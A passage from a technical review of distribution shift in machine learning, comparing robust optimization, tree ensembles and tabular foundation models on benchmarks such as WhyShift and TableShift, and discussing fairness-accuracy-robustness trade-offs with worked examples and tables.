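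If a model's confidence depends on the amount of data, it is likely to decline to answer more often for small groups. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) sorted the people in the Adult census records into cells with identical recorded features and found 37% of non-white people in cells of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. They propose abstaining only when the data rule out both answers, as when exactly half of 100 identical people have the outcome. For small cells, their classifier relies on the larger groups that contain them. This avoids penalizing people for being rare, but it assumes that people in small cells resemble the larger group.

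Abstention can have legal consequences too. In *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues analyse hypothetical credit and reoffending models under UK law. If a model is uncertain more often about one group, more of its members go through slower manual review, which the paper argues could amount to unlawful discrimination. Sargeant and colleagues consider it legally safer to show the prediction with a warning, but they are unsure whether this leads to better decisions. Abstention can also conceal deliberate discrimination. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) shows that a lender could train a model to appear uncertain about chosen applicants, and offers auditors a way to detect this.

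## Which methods hold up on real distribution shifts?

Developers of a new method usually choose the shifts they test it on, and many create those shifts by resampling. Independent comparisons instead use data collected from different places, years or groups of people, and they tune every method the same way. The most thorough comparisons use tabular data, such as hospital and census records.

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a testbed called WhyShift. By August 2025 it had grown to 8 data sets, 172 pairs of source and deployment distributions, 45 methods and 90,000 method configurations. Y|X shifts were the most common kind, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. Among the DRO methods, the type of model and the hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the size of a network) affected the results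 more than the ambiguity set or its radius.

The 2023 version used US census records and traffic data. The models predicted, for example, whether a person earns at least $50,000 or whether a taxi ride takes at least half an hour. Liu and colleagues trained each model on one state, city or year and tested it on another. They tried 200 configurations of each of 22 methods and, for each method, kept the configuration with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training state, city or year.

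### Separating X shift from Y|X shift

A model may do worse at a new hospital because the patients are different or because similar patients have different outcomes. To separate the two causes, Liu and colleagues use an intermediate population $S$ made up of the kinds of patients that are common in both places. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the densities of the features under the source and deployment distributions, the density of $S$ is

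$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}$$

Let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's expected losses on patients with features $x$ in the two places. The total change in loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big)$$

The middle term compares the two places on the same mix of patients, so it measures the effect of Y|X shift. Only the mix changes in the other two terms, so they measure the effect of X shift (covariate shift).

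Suppose 80% of patients at the old hospital are young and 80% at the new hospital are old, which makes $S$ half young and half old. At the old hospital, the model's loss is 0.1 on young patients and 0.2 on old ones. At the new hospital, it is 0.15 and 0.3. The average loss therefore rises by 0.15, from 0.12 to 0.27. X shift accounts for half of this increase (0.03 + 0.045 = 0.075) and Y|X shift for the other half.

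With real data, a second classifier learns to tell source records from deployment records, and its predicted probabilities determine the weights that make either sample match $S$. The table shows the results for XGBoost, a tree ensemble that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. $R^2$ is the share of variation in deployment accuracy, across all methods and configurations, that a straight-line fit to source accuracy explains.

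| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to Y\|X shift | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Recent move, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride time, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
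| Public health insurance in New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last shift by resampling, because none of the natural shifts between places was mainly an X shift. Source accuracy predicted deployment accuracy much better in the two cases where X shift dominated.

Y|X shift was the main cause in 80% or 87% of the 169 pairs with a drop of more than eight points (the paper gives both percentages). These figures don't measure how common Y|X shift is among milder changes.

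Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the main reason. In the Puerto Rico example, the relation between features and income changed most for college-educated people in fields such as management, finance and education. Because these jobs often depend on language, Liu and colleagues added each person's English proficiency to the data, which reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same variable made no significant difference when they moved the model from California to South Dakota, so a developer who doesn't know the destination can't tell which variable to collect.

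The testbed also casts doubt on some familiar fairness benchmarks. On Adult and COMPAS, Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on the largest demographic group did almost as well on the smallest group as a model trained on that smallest group. A method that succeeds on demographic shifts in these data sets may therefore never have been tested on a serious Y|X shift.

### What the result says about DRO

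DRO's poor results are consistent with its guarantees, which concern the worst distribution in the ambiguity set. A new state may lie outside the set, or inside it but far from the worst case. But developers choose DRO in the hope that its worst cases resemble the shifts they will meet, and on these data the worst cases apparently did not. An f-divergence ball contains many Y|X shifts, but the worst distribution in it puts more weight on whichever records the model predicts badly, and these are not necessarily the records of people whose incomes depend on speaking English.

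The choice of measure also matters. WhyShift mainly compares accuracy, and Hu and colleagues proved that f-divergence DRO has no advantage over ERM in worst-case error rate. A comparison of calibrated risks, or of losses on small subgroups, could give different results.

In the 2023 version, the DRO methods trained ordinary neural networks while many of their competitors used XGBoost, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the model type. DRO was competitive in three of the seven cases in the table (the recent moves, the taxi rides and the change in age) and did worse than other methods in the remaining four. Its accuracy also varied widely between configurations.

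### Tree ensembles and TableShift

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 prediction tasks, several of them medical. It included only tasks on which a well-tuned tree ensemble lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy under the shift. The loss was 1.3 points for predicting income in another region of the United States, 6.3 points for predicting deaths in intensive care among patients with a different type of insurance, and 34.5 points for predicting pupils' answers at new schools.

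No method consistently beat the tree ensembles. The robust methods tended to have a smaller gap between source and deployment accuracy, but only because they were less accurate on the source. For example, a model that falls from 80% to 75% has a larger gap than one that falls from 76% to 74%, but it is more accurate on both the source and deployment data.

In *Subgroup Robustness Grows on Trees* (2022), Gardner, Popović and Schmidt trained more than 340,000 configurations on eight data sets and found that tree ensembles also did well across subgroups, even compared with methods designed for robustness or fairness. In WhyShift, tree ensembles were among the more accurate methods in six of the seven cases, but they lost about as much accuracy as the others when the distribution changed. They seem to do well after the shift because they fit the source data better. Kolesnikov (2023) found that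 ERM also did well against other methods in regression, on three industrial data sets that included weather and power consumption.

TableShift reports a correlation of 0.81 between source and deployment accuracy, whereas WhyShift often finds only a weak relation. This may be partly because TableShift pools all its tasks. Some tasks are easier than others on both source and deployment data, which produces a correlation even if source accuracy is little help in choosing a model for a given task. WhyShift looks at one pair of distributions at a time, which is closer to the developer's problem.

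The studies also disagree about what causes the losses. In TableShift, the gap grew with the change in how common the positive label was (a correlation of about 0.7) and had no clear relation to the measured change in $P(Y \mid X)$. But label shift usually changes $P(Y \mid X)$ too, as the medical test example showed, so the same change could count as label shift in one study and Y|X shift in the other. The TableShift methods that target label shift did not close the gap, and they often lowered accuracy on both the training and deployment distributions.

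### Does broad pretraining do more than a robust objective?

Earlier work on images had also found ordinary baselines hard to beat. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed that trains models on several kinds of images, such as photographs and sketches, and tests them on a new kind. Carefully tuned ERM did as well as the specialised methods. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collected shifts from practice, such as tissue slides from new hospitals, and found that models trained with existing robust methods still performed much worse on shifted data than on data like their training set.

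Broader training data helped more. CLIP, the model behind the satellite classifier that held up best in Africa, was trained on captioned images. It lost far less accuracy than earlier classifiers when the style of the images changed. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) varied the possible causes of this improvement one at a time. The diversity of the training images explained most of it, while the loss function contributed little or nothing.

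Training on more varied data may help less with tables than with images. A photograph's label depends almost entirely on what the photograph shows, so a model that has seen more kinds of pictures can label more of them correctly. But a census record omits much of what determines a person's income, and training on other data can't fill in what that record is missing.

Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on very many tables, often synthetic ones. The user supplies labelled training data and the new cases, and the model predicts the new labels without further training. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on three TableShift tasks (only seven on the largest task, because of the memory required). AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, depending on the shift. The models that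 scored highest after the shift were generally those that had scored highest before it, so their advantage came from a better fit to the source distribution, not from a smaller drop.

Loza and colleagues also compare pretraining on real and synthetic tables. They count the TabPFN family as pretrained on real data, but other researchers describe it as pretrained on synthetic data, so the comparison can't show which kind of pretraining is better.

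*BeyondArena*, the benchmark in *Beyond IID* (2026), covers 142 data sets and separates those where a model must predict for unseen groups, such as a new country or hospital. Foundation models did well on random splits and small data sets. On unseen groups and on data sets with more than 100,000 training rows, they fell behind tree ensembles and ordinary neural networks that had been tuned on the data. After accounting for data set size, they had a significant weakness in predicting for unseen groups but not for later periods. The foundation models were not fine-tuned, and the way the benchmark prepared grouped data put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

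### A robust objective on top of a pretrained model

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, combine the two approaches. TabPFN, the foundation model they start from, makes its prediction by a weighted vote. It gives each labelled training example a weight for the new case, and the probability of a label is the total weight of the examples that have it. If 90% of the examples come from majority groups, a minority patient's prediction may depend mostly on majority patients. The method has three steps:

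1. Sort the training examples with each label into clusters, using TabPFN's internal representation of them. These clusters serve as estimated groups.
2. Set aside 30% of the examples to measure losses, and use the rest for the vote.
3. Run Group DRO on the estimated groups, updating only the 8,320 parameters (0.016% of the model) that adjust the weights in the vote.

In a simulation, the median share of the vote that came from a minority case's own group rose from 23% to 56%.

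A second version splits or resamples the training data into several subsets and has TabPFN predict from each. It then trains for the worst mixture of these predictions while allowing small changes to the inputs.

Kim and colleagues tested both versions on five public data sets, where training and test cases came from the same source, and on three shifts between US states. They formed four groups by combining each attribute, such as sex, with the label. The mean in the table weights these groups equally. GEORGE, an older method, trains an ordinary neural network with Group DRO on estimated groups.

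| Method | Five data sets, mean | Five data sets, worst group | New state, mean | New state, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 72.14% | 44.67% | 77.17% | 62.63% |
| XGBoost | 72.88% | 46.03% | 78.15% | 64.33% |
| TabPFN | 73.75% | 47.94% | 78.15% | 64.17% |
| GEORGE | 72.69% | 62.89% | 73.56% | 62.86% |
| TabPFN with Group DRO | 79.31% | 72.57% | 78.54% | 68.32% |
| TabPFN with mixed predictions | 79.12% | 69.31% | 79.15% | 71.89% |

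Pretraining alone made little difference. In the new states, TabPFN and XGBoost had the same mean accuracy to two decimal places. DRO without groups made little difference either. On the five data sets, CVaR, chi-square and KL DRO had worst-group accuracies between 43% and 48%, about the same as XGBoost's, and their mean accuracies were lower than XGBoost's. Kim and colleagues took the three DRO results from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the methods.

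Group DRO on top of TabPFN raised worst-group accuracy by almost 25 points. When Kim and colleagues trained the same 8,320 parameters with the ordinary objective, worst-group accuracy was only 47.34%, so the gain came from the robust objective. This is the clearest example in these comparisons of a DRO objective making a large difference, and it agrees with the earlier finding that using groups matters more than the exact shape of the ambiguity set.

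The size of the gain partly reflects how Kim and colleagues measured it. Each group contains people with only one label, so the worst group is often people with the rarer label whom the model misclassifies. In one data set, about 85% of visits to a shop's website end without a purchase. A model that predicts purchases more often does better on the worst group and can also raise the mean, which counts both labels equally, but its accuracy over all visits may fall. Ordinary fine-tuning with extra weight on the rarer label reached only 48.35%, which suggests that using the groups helps beyond reweighting the labels.

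The gains were much smaller on real distribution shifts. Across the three moves between states, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by an average of about four points, and mixed predictions raised it by about eight. But when the model moved from Massachusetts to Michigan, Group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy from 71.86% to 66.43%. Performance recovered with the true groups, so Kim and colleagues suspect that the estimated groups did not match those in the test.

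### Fairness at a new hospital

*Diagnosing Failures of Fairness Transfer across Distribution Shift in Real-World Medical Settings* (Schrouff et al., 2022) examines whether medical models stay fair when they are used at a new site. In models for skin conditions and for electronic health records, fairness at the original site did not reliably transfer. Statistical tests guided by a causal diagram showed that several parts of the distribution had changed together, such as who the patients were and which conditions they had, so a correction designed for one kind of shift can't be expected to work.

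In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether disease classifiers that are fair at one site stay fair at others, mainly using six collections of chest X-rays from different countries. Such classifiers can infer a patient's demographic group from an X-ray and use it as a shortcut. Correcting for this produced models that were accurate and fair at the original site, but the models that best balanced accuracy and fairness there were often not the best elsewhere. The fairest models at new sites tended to be those that encoded the least demographic information in their internal representations.

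This gives developers something to measure before deployment and lends some support to adversarial debiasing, which deliberately removes such information. But it is a tendency across the models and sites in one study, so it doesn't guarantee fairness at any particular hospital.

### Choosing settings without deployment data

Every comparison above depends on how the researchers chose each method's settings. DRO needs a radius, and most methods need a learning rate and a penalty. Developers usually pick the values that do best on held-out source data, but this can cancel the effect of robust training. In the running example, model A has the lower average loss on held-out patients from the old hospital, so a developer who compares average losses will discard model B even if DRO finds it.

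WhyShift and TableShift both chose settings by accuracy on the source distribution in their main results, so their finding that robust methods do no better partly reflects this rule. However, a developer who knows nothing about the deployment distribution has few alternatives. For the shift from California to Puerto Rico, WhyShift also tried choosing the settings with the smallest performance gap between subgroups, or with the best performance on the worst subgroup. Neither rule did significantly better than choosing by source accuracy.

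Choosing configurations by their accuracy on data from Puerto Rico improved DRO substantially, so good DRO configurations existed, but selection on the source data had not found them. Tree ensembles also improved substantially, so DRO was not the only method limited by a lack of information about Puerto Rico. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already argued that a robust method is incomplete unless its developers specify how to choose its settings.

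When records come from several hospitals, it is better to hold out whole hospitals when choosing settings. In *BeyondArena*, holding out whole groups or periods for tuning worked better on average than holding out random rows, although it didn't change the ranking of the models. The choice of test data had a larger effect. On two data sets with groups, testing on random rows instead of unseen groups changed the ranking considerably (rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.60, where 1 means no change). Therefore, the method that performs best on a random split may not be the best one for a new hospital.

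Some settings may matter little. When Kim and colleagues varied the radius for small input changes in their second method from 0 to 1, worst-group accuracy on held-out Adult data changed by less than 0.1 points. The number of clusters mattered much more. Raising it from two to eight per label lowered worst-group accuracy on the five data sets from 72.57% to 61.39%.

Even a few labelled cases from the place where a model will be used can help more than a change of method. Liu and colleagues added 250 people from Puerto Rico to the training data and found that accuracy improved more when they chose people from groups where the relation between features and income had changed most. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) notes that DRO had proved ineffective on real tabular shifts, and also uses deployment data.

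### Little independent evidence for assumption-free methods

Neither TableShift nor the 2023 version of WhyShift includes CUMA, which matches curvature across groups, or RFR, which limits sensitivity to changes in the model's weights. The evidence for both methods comes from their own developers, who tested them on a few shifts in census records and portraits. Some of those tests used Adult, where the relation between features and income differs little between demographic groups. Both methods also have penalties to tune, and a practitioner can use source data to check how much a penalty lowers accuracy, but not how much fairness it will preserve elsewhere.

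The closest evidence to an outside test comes from FAM, a related method that Kim and colleagues use as a baseline. FAM also favours models whose loss changes little when the weights change, but it has no fairness objective. On the five data sets, its worst-group accuracy was 48.71%, compared with 44.67% for an ordinary neural network, but its mean accuracy was 70.18%, compared with 72.14%. These figures come from training runs by different research teams, and the data sets involve no change of place or time.

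## What do accuracy, fairness and robustness cost one another?

Some of the accuracy that fair and robust methods lose in tests is unavoidable, and some is due to a poor method or too few records. The Pareto frontier helps to separate the two. A model is on the frontier if no available model does better on one goal without doing worse on another. Switching from one frontier model to another therefore always means doing worse on at least one goal, whereas a model off the frontier can be replaced by one that does better on some goal and no worse on the rest.

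Suppose the developers in the running example also have a model C, with a loss of 0.5 on both groups.

| | Loss on majority | Loss on minority | Gap | Average, 10% minority | Average, 50% minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Model C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the goals are a low loss for each of the two groups, models A and B are on the frontier, and choosing between them means favouring one group. Model C is off the frontier, because B is just as good for the minority and better for the majority. But C has a loss of 0.5 for both groups, so its average loss is 0.5 at any mix of the two. A developer who looked only for equal losses, or only for an average loss that stays the same when the mix changes, would choose C.

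Worst-group loss doesn't rule out C either, since B and C tie at 0.5 and the developer has to break the tie by average loss. C's loss is also stable only against changes in the mix of groups. If patients within both groups became harder to diagnose, it could rise to 0.8 for everyone. The loss would then be equal across groups, but neither stable nor low. Equality, stability and good worst-case performance are therefore different aims.

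The frontier also depends on which models are available. With more minority records, the developers might train a model with losses of 0.1 and 0.5. This model would do at least as well as A and B for each group, so the developers would no longer have to accept B's extra loss of 0.04 when there is no shift.

### Levelling down

Replacing B with C would be levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary model that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases in Black patients than in white ones. Say it catches 70% of future cancers in Black patients and 90% in white patients. The developers can catch 80% of the cancers in Black patients by lowering the alert threshold for them, but this causes more false alarms. If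 any further false alarms would be unacceptable, the only way left to equalize the rates is to catch only 80% of the cancers in white patients too, which doesn't help any Black patients.

Fairness methods tend to level down because they are designed to find the most accurate model that satisfies the constraint. Reversing a prediction reduces accuracy only slightly when the prediction is uncertain. For a patient with a 48% risk, changing the prediction from healthy to sick raises the expected number of errors by 0.04. For a patient with a 20% risk, it raises it by 0.6. The most accurate way to close a gap is therefore to change uncertain predictions in both groups, in opposite directions. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, slightly modified in one case, and both toolkits closed gaps by raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. Developers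 can easily miss this because researchers usually report the gap but not each group's rate.

A loss to the better-off group isn't levelling down if it helps someone else. For example, if a clinic has 100 places, referring fewer majority patients makes room for others. Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that don't help anyone else, and they conclude that developers can rarely justify such losses in practice.

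Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested a range of fairness methods for image classifiers on the CelebA portraits, with sex as the protected attribute. All the existing methods lowered accuracy for both groups. They narrowed the gap because accuracy fell further in the group that had started with higher accuracy.

A large network fits its training images almost perfectly, so a fairness penalty, like Group DRO under standard training, has almost no gap between groups to correct on those images. The gap on new images comes from differences in how well the network generalizes to each group. A penalty can still shrink that gap by making the network less accurate overall, since a classifier that guesses at random satisfies equalized odds perfectly.

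Zietlow and colleagues instead generated extra training images for whichever group was doing worst. With four groups, defined by sex and label, this raised worst-group accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% and cut the gap in true positive rates from 22.0 to 12.3 points. Average accuracy still fell, from 87.4% to 85.8%. With only two groups and a smaller training set, average accuracy improved and worst-group accuracy rose from 85.7% to 85.9%. But the gap in true positive rates grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so someone who judged the method by the gap would have rejected it.

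They recommend judging a model by its error on the group where it does worst and collecting more data from that group. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum standard for every group, such as a lowest acceptable true positive rate. In the running example, B and C both meet a limit of 0.5 on each group's loss, and B is then chosen because its average loss is lower.

### Costs that no fairness method can avoid

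A model that satisfies demographic parity must make errors when a disease is more common in one group. Suppose 20% of the majority and 50% of the minority are sick, and the model refers the same share $r$ of each group. Its error rates in the two groups are at least $|r - 0.2|$ and $|r - 0.5|$, which add up to at least 0.3 for any $r$. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates always add up to at least the difference in disease frequency, however good the algorithm is and however much data it is trained on.

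The bound doesn't determine which group the errors fall on. If the minority makes up 10% of patients, the most accurate choice is to refer 20% of each group. The average error can then be as low as 3%, but all the errors fall on the minority. A requirement meant to protect the minority would harm it by leaving 60% of its sick patients without a referral.

Equalized odds does not require a minimum loss of accuracy, because a perfect predictor satisfies it. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) makes the same point about equal error rates. These requirements can reduce accuracy only because real predictors are imperfect, so better measurements can shrink the loss.

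Fairness measures can also conflict with one another. If a model's risk scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals the share of its members who are sick. Groups with different disease rates therefore have different average scores, as *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) points out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates 20,000 people in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. With calibrated scores and a common threshold, the group with the higher base rate always had more false positives and fewer false negatives. A separate threshold for each group can equalize the error rates. A 2021 study of criminal justice, education and housing programmes, cited in the same work, found that adjusting predictions in this way after training usually reduced accuracy only slightly.

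### Small samples and the frontier

Even a developer who knows which trade-off to aim for has to estimate the model from limited data. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, which they revised in 2026, study what happens when a single linear model has to serve two groups. They count the gap as a goal alongside the two losses, so model C would be on their frontier. A weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 expresses how much the first group's loss matters:

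$$\min_{\theta} \; \lambda R_1(\theta) + (1-\lambda) R_2(\theta)$$

As $\lambda$ varies, the solutions trace out the whole frontier if each group's best model has a lower loss on that group than on the other. In that case, the fairest model on the frontier lies between the two groups' best models, so moving towards it from one group's best model lowers the other group's loss. The running example doesn't meet this condition, because B is the minority's best model but has a lower loss on the majority. The last step towards equality, from B to C, is therefore pure levelling down, since it raises the majority's loss without lowering the minority's.

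A model trained on a finite sample differs from the optimal one, and the difference affects groups unequally. Suppose the right prediction is $-1$ for one group and $+1$ for the other, and both groups have equal weight. The best single prediction under squared error is 0, with a loss of 1 for each group. If the estimate is 0.1 instead, the average loss rises only to 1.01, but the loss is 1.21 for the first group and 0.81 for the second.

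Fallah and colleagues show that this pattern is general. With $n$ records per group, the weighted loss rises by order $1/n$, while each group's loss can change by order $1/\sqrt{n}$, up for one group and down for the other. A developer who monitors only the weighted loss can end up with a noticeably different trade-off from the one intended.

Estimation errors can harm one group more than another even when both have the same number of records. In simulations with 30 records per group, one group's features varied 2.5 times as much as the other's, and estimation error raised that group's loss more on average. When the features varied equally, the two losses rose by about the same amount, even though one group had 50 records and the other 30. This happens because both groups share one model, so data from either group improve it for both, and an error in the model raises loss more for the group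 whose features vary more.

The best way to split a data-collection budget between groups depends on whether the developer already knows how the features vary in each group, perhaps from records without diagnoses. If so, more records should come from the group with more weight, noisier outcomes or more varied features. If not, the best split gets closer to equal the more the relation between features and outcomes differs between groups. These results are for linear regression and extend approximately to models such as logistic regression.

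### One model for two populations

More data can't remove the conflict when the relation between features and outcomes differs between two hospitals (a Y|X shift), because no single model can then be the best one at both. Under covariate shift alone, patients with the same features have the same risk at either hospital, so a flexible enough model can be the best one at both.

Suppose patients with a certain record have a 20% risk at one hospital and a 60% risk at another, and the model must predict a single risk $q$ for both. Where the true risk is $p$, the expected squared error is

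$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

and the second term is uncertainty that no prediction can remove. A prediction of 0.2 is best for the first hospital and 0.6 for the second. Any value in between is a compromise, and moving it helps one hospital at the other's expense.

Using DRO doesn't remove this choice. If the ambiguity set contains both hospitals, the worst-case loss is lowest at $q = 0.5$, where both losses are 0.25. This prediction is much closer to the second hospital's true risk, because outcomes there are harder to predict and even the best model for that hospital has a higher loss. A developer who wanted to minimize the largest gap between the loss at each hospital and the loss of that hospital's own best model would choose $q = 0.4$.

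A separate model for each population would resolve the conflict, as would a feature that explains the difference between populations, but neither is always possible. Fallah and colleagues note that a common interpretation of the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act rules out separate lending models for different groups, even though credit scores predict default less reliably for historically underserved groups. Developers also can't train a separate model for a hospital that hasn't opened, because it has no patient data yet.

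### Accuracy and robustness

Improving robustness also unavoidably reduces accuracy on some tasks. The clearest evidence concerns adversarial robustness, the ability to resist small, deliberate changes to the input. A classifier's error under such changes is its ordinary error plus its boundary error, the share of inputs it classifies correctly but would misclassify after a small change.

Suppose one test identifies a disease correctly in 99% of patients, but a tiny measurement error can reverse its result. A second test is right in only 90% of patients, but small measurement errors don't affect it. A model that uses the first test has an error rate of 1% without an adversary, but an adversary can make it wrong about every patient. A model that uses only the second test has an error rate of 10% with or without an adversary. More patient records would not change these rates. The survey *Trustworthy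 Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes experiments by Tsipras and colleagues in which ordinary and robust classifiers learned different features, so the trade-off would persist even with infinite data.

Accuracy and robustness don't always conflict. If every sick patient differs from every healthy patient by more than twice the size of the largest change a classifier must withstand, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to those changes. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) with a small ambiguity set can also improve accuracy by reducing overfitting.

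### Does a fairness constraint help after a shift?

Fairness training might make a model more robust to a change in the mix of groups. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) examine this in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* They compare the ERM model with the most accurate model that has the same loss on every group, and assume that a shift changes only the groups' shares. If ERM's losses are $R_{\text{maj}}$ and $R_{\text{min}}$ and the equal-loss model has a loss of $c$, the constraint lowers the average loss once the minority's share exceeds

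$$\frac{c - R_{\text{maj}}}{R_{\text{min}} - R_{\text{maj}}}$$

For models A and C, this is $0.4/0.9$, or about 44%. At a hospital where half the patients belong to the minority, the constraint lowers the average loss from ERM's 0.55 to 0.50, but model B's loss is much lower, at 0.35.

Under a stricter condition, that the best possible model for the new hospital has equal losses across groups, constrained training will find that model, however unrepresentative the training mix is. A model with equal losses has the same average loss at every mix of groups, so the training mix doesn't affect which of these models ranks first. The condition fails in the running example because B, the best model at a 50% minority share, has unequal losses. Maity and colleagues prove a similar result for equalized odds, provided the overall frequency of the label also stays the same.

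One experiment used the COMPAS records, with four groups formed by race and sex. When the test data were resampled to make the groups equally large, a model trained for equalized odds was 65.2% accurate, compared with 63.4% for a model with only a loose fairness constraint. Without resampling, the equalized-odds model was slightly less accurate, at 66.0% versus 66.8%.

*Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) argues that gains like this can come from indirectly correcting the mix of groups. A developer who knows the new mix can correct for it directly by reweighting the training data, and the constraint may then reduce accuracy. The COMPAS test did not compare the constraint with reweighting. Unlike reweighting, though, the constraint doesn't require the developer to know the new mix.

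*Stochastic set-valued optimization and its application to robust learning* (2026) suggests that fairness might also help by discouraging rules that depend heavily on group membership. In its tests, training for both accuracy and fairness gave fairer results than ERM under shift, and adding a robust objective made fairness even more stable.

### Fair models can be easier to fool

The results differ if robustness means resistance to small input changes. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, analyse a classifier with a single threshold. They simplify the mathematics by using the two labels as the two groups.

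Suppose healthy patients' test results follow a bell curve centred at −1 with a standard deviation of 1. Sick patients are equally common, and their results are centred at 1 with a standard deviation of 5. The threshold with the fewest errors is about 0.79, which misclassifies 4% of healthy and 48% of sick patients. Equal error rates require a threshold of about −0.67, which misclassifies 37% of each group.

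The fair threshold lies where healthy patients' results are densely packed, so many correct predictions are close to it. A change of 0.1 in the test result could turn 2.3% of all predictions from right to wrong, compared with 0.8% at the most accurate threshold. The most accurate threshold lies between the fair one and the one that best resists such changes, so adjusting it for fairness makes it less robust.

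Tran and colleagues found the same effect in neural networks. In a test on photographs of faces, networks trained with a fairness penalty had boundary errors up to 9% larger than those of ordinary networks. Part of this increase comes from the usual training losses, which weight a case far on the wrong side of the boundary so heavily that it pulls the boundary towards itself. Capping the loss on each case weakened this pull and reduced the vulnerability.

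Training for adversarial robustness can harm fairness. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) reviews evidence that this training lowers accuracy on unchanged inputs and widens the gaps in accuracy between classes. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) reports that the gaps grow as the model trains against larger input changes, and that penalizing variation between classes reduces the gaps.

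These findings don't contradict those of Maity and colleagues. The mix of groups can change without moving any patient closer to the decision boundary, and a small change to a patient's record doesn't affect the mix. A fairness constraint can therefore make a model more robust to a new mix of groups but less robust to small changes in patients' records.

### The cost of fairness or the cost of accuracy

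Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, argue that calling this a trade-off already involves value judgements. Researchers often write about the "cost of fairness" but rarely about the "cost of accuracy", so only fairness has to be justified. In the running example, switching from model A to model B adds 0.04 to the average loss, while switching from B to A adds 0.5 to the minority's loss. Which of these drawbacks a developer sees depends on which model they start from.

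Measured accuracy also depends on the recorded labels. If lenders wrongly marked qualified Black applicants as likely defaulters, a model that repeats their mistake counts as accurate. Approving those applicants would be fairer and more accurate, but accuracy measured against the lenders' records would fall. Cooper and Abrams also question the assumption that collecting more data on marginalized people is a reasonable remedy. Zietlow and colleagues recommend that remedy for the worst-off group.

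Some conflict would remain even if all the labels were correct, because A and B would still favour different groups. But the argument implies that a measured trade-off depends on the labels, the starting point and the measure of fairness. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness*, applied 12 fairness methods to three data sets and found that the choice of fairness measure changed which trade-offs appeared. They call the conflict between fairness and robustness inevitable, but tests on three data sets can't establish that.

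### The families compared

The table compares what each family of methods assumes and gives up. The guarantees hold for an exact solution and leave out sampling error.

| Family | What it assumes | What it guarantees | What it gives up | How it fails if the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting sets (CVaR, KL, chi-square) | New patients resemble recorded ones, in moderately different proportions | A limit on the average loss for every reweighting in the set | Some average accuracy; gaps between groups can remain | The limit doesn't cover new kinds of patients |
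| Wasserstein sets | New patients are, on average, within a chosen distance of recorded ones | A limit on the average loss that also covers unseen cases | Accuracy on real patients, if the set includes impossible ones; gaps can remain | Larger shifts can exceed the limit, and a poorly chosen distance can make a harmful shift count as large |
| Group sets | The developer knows the groups, and only their shares change | An average loss no higher than the worst-group loss at any mix | Some accuracy for the majority; gaps can remain | Changes within a group, or the wrong groups, can raise the loss past the limit |
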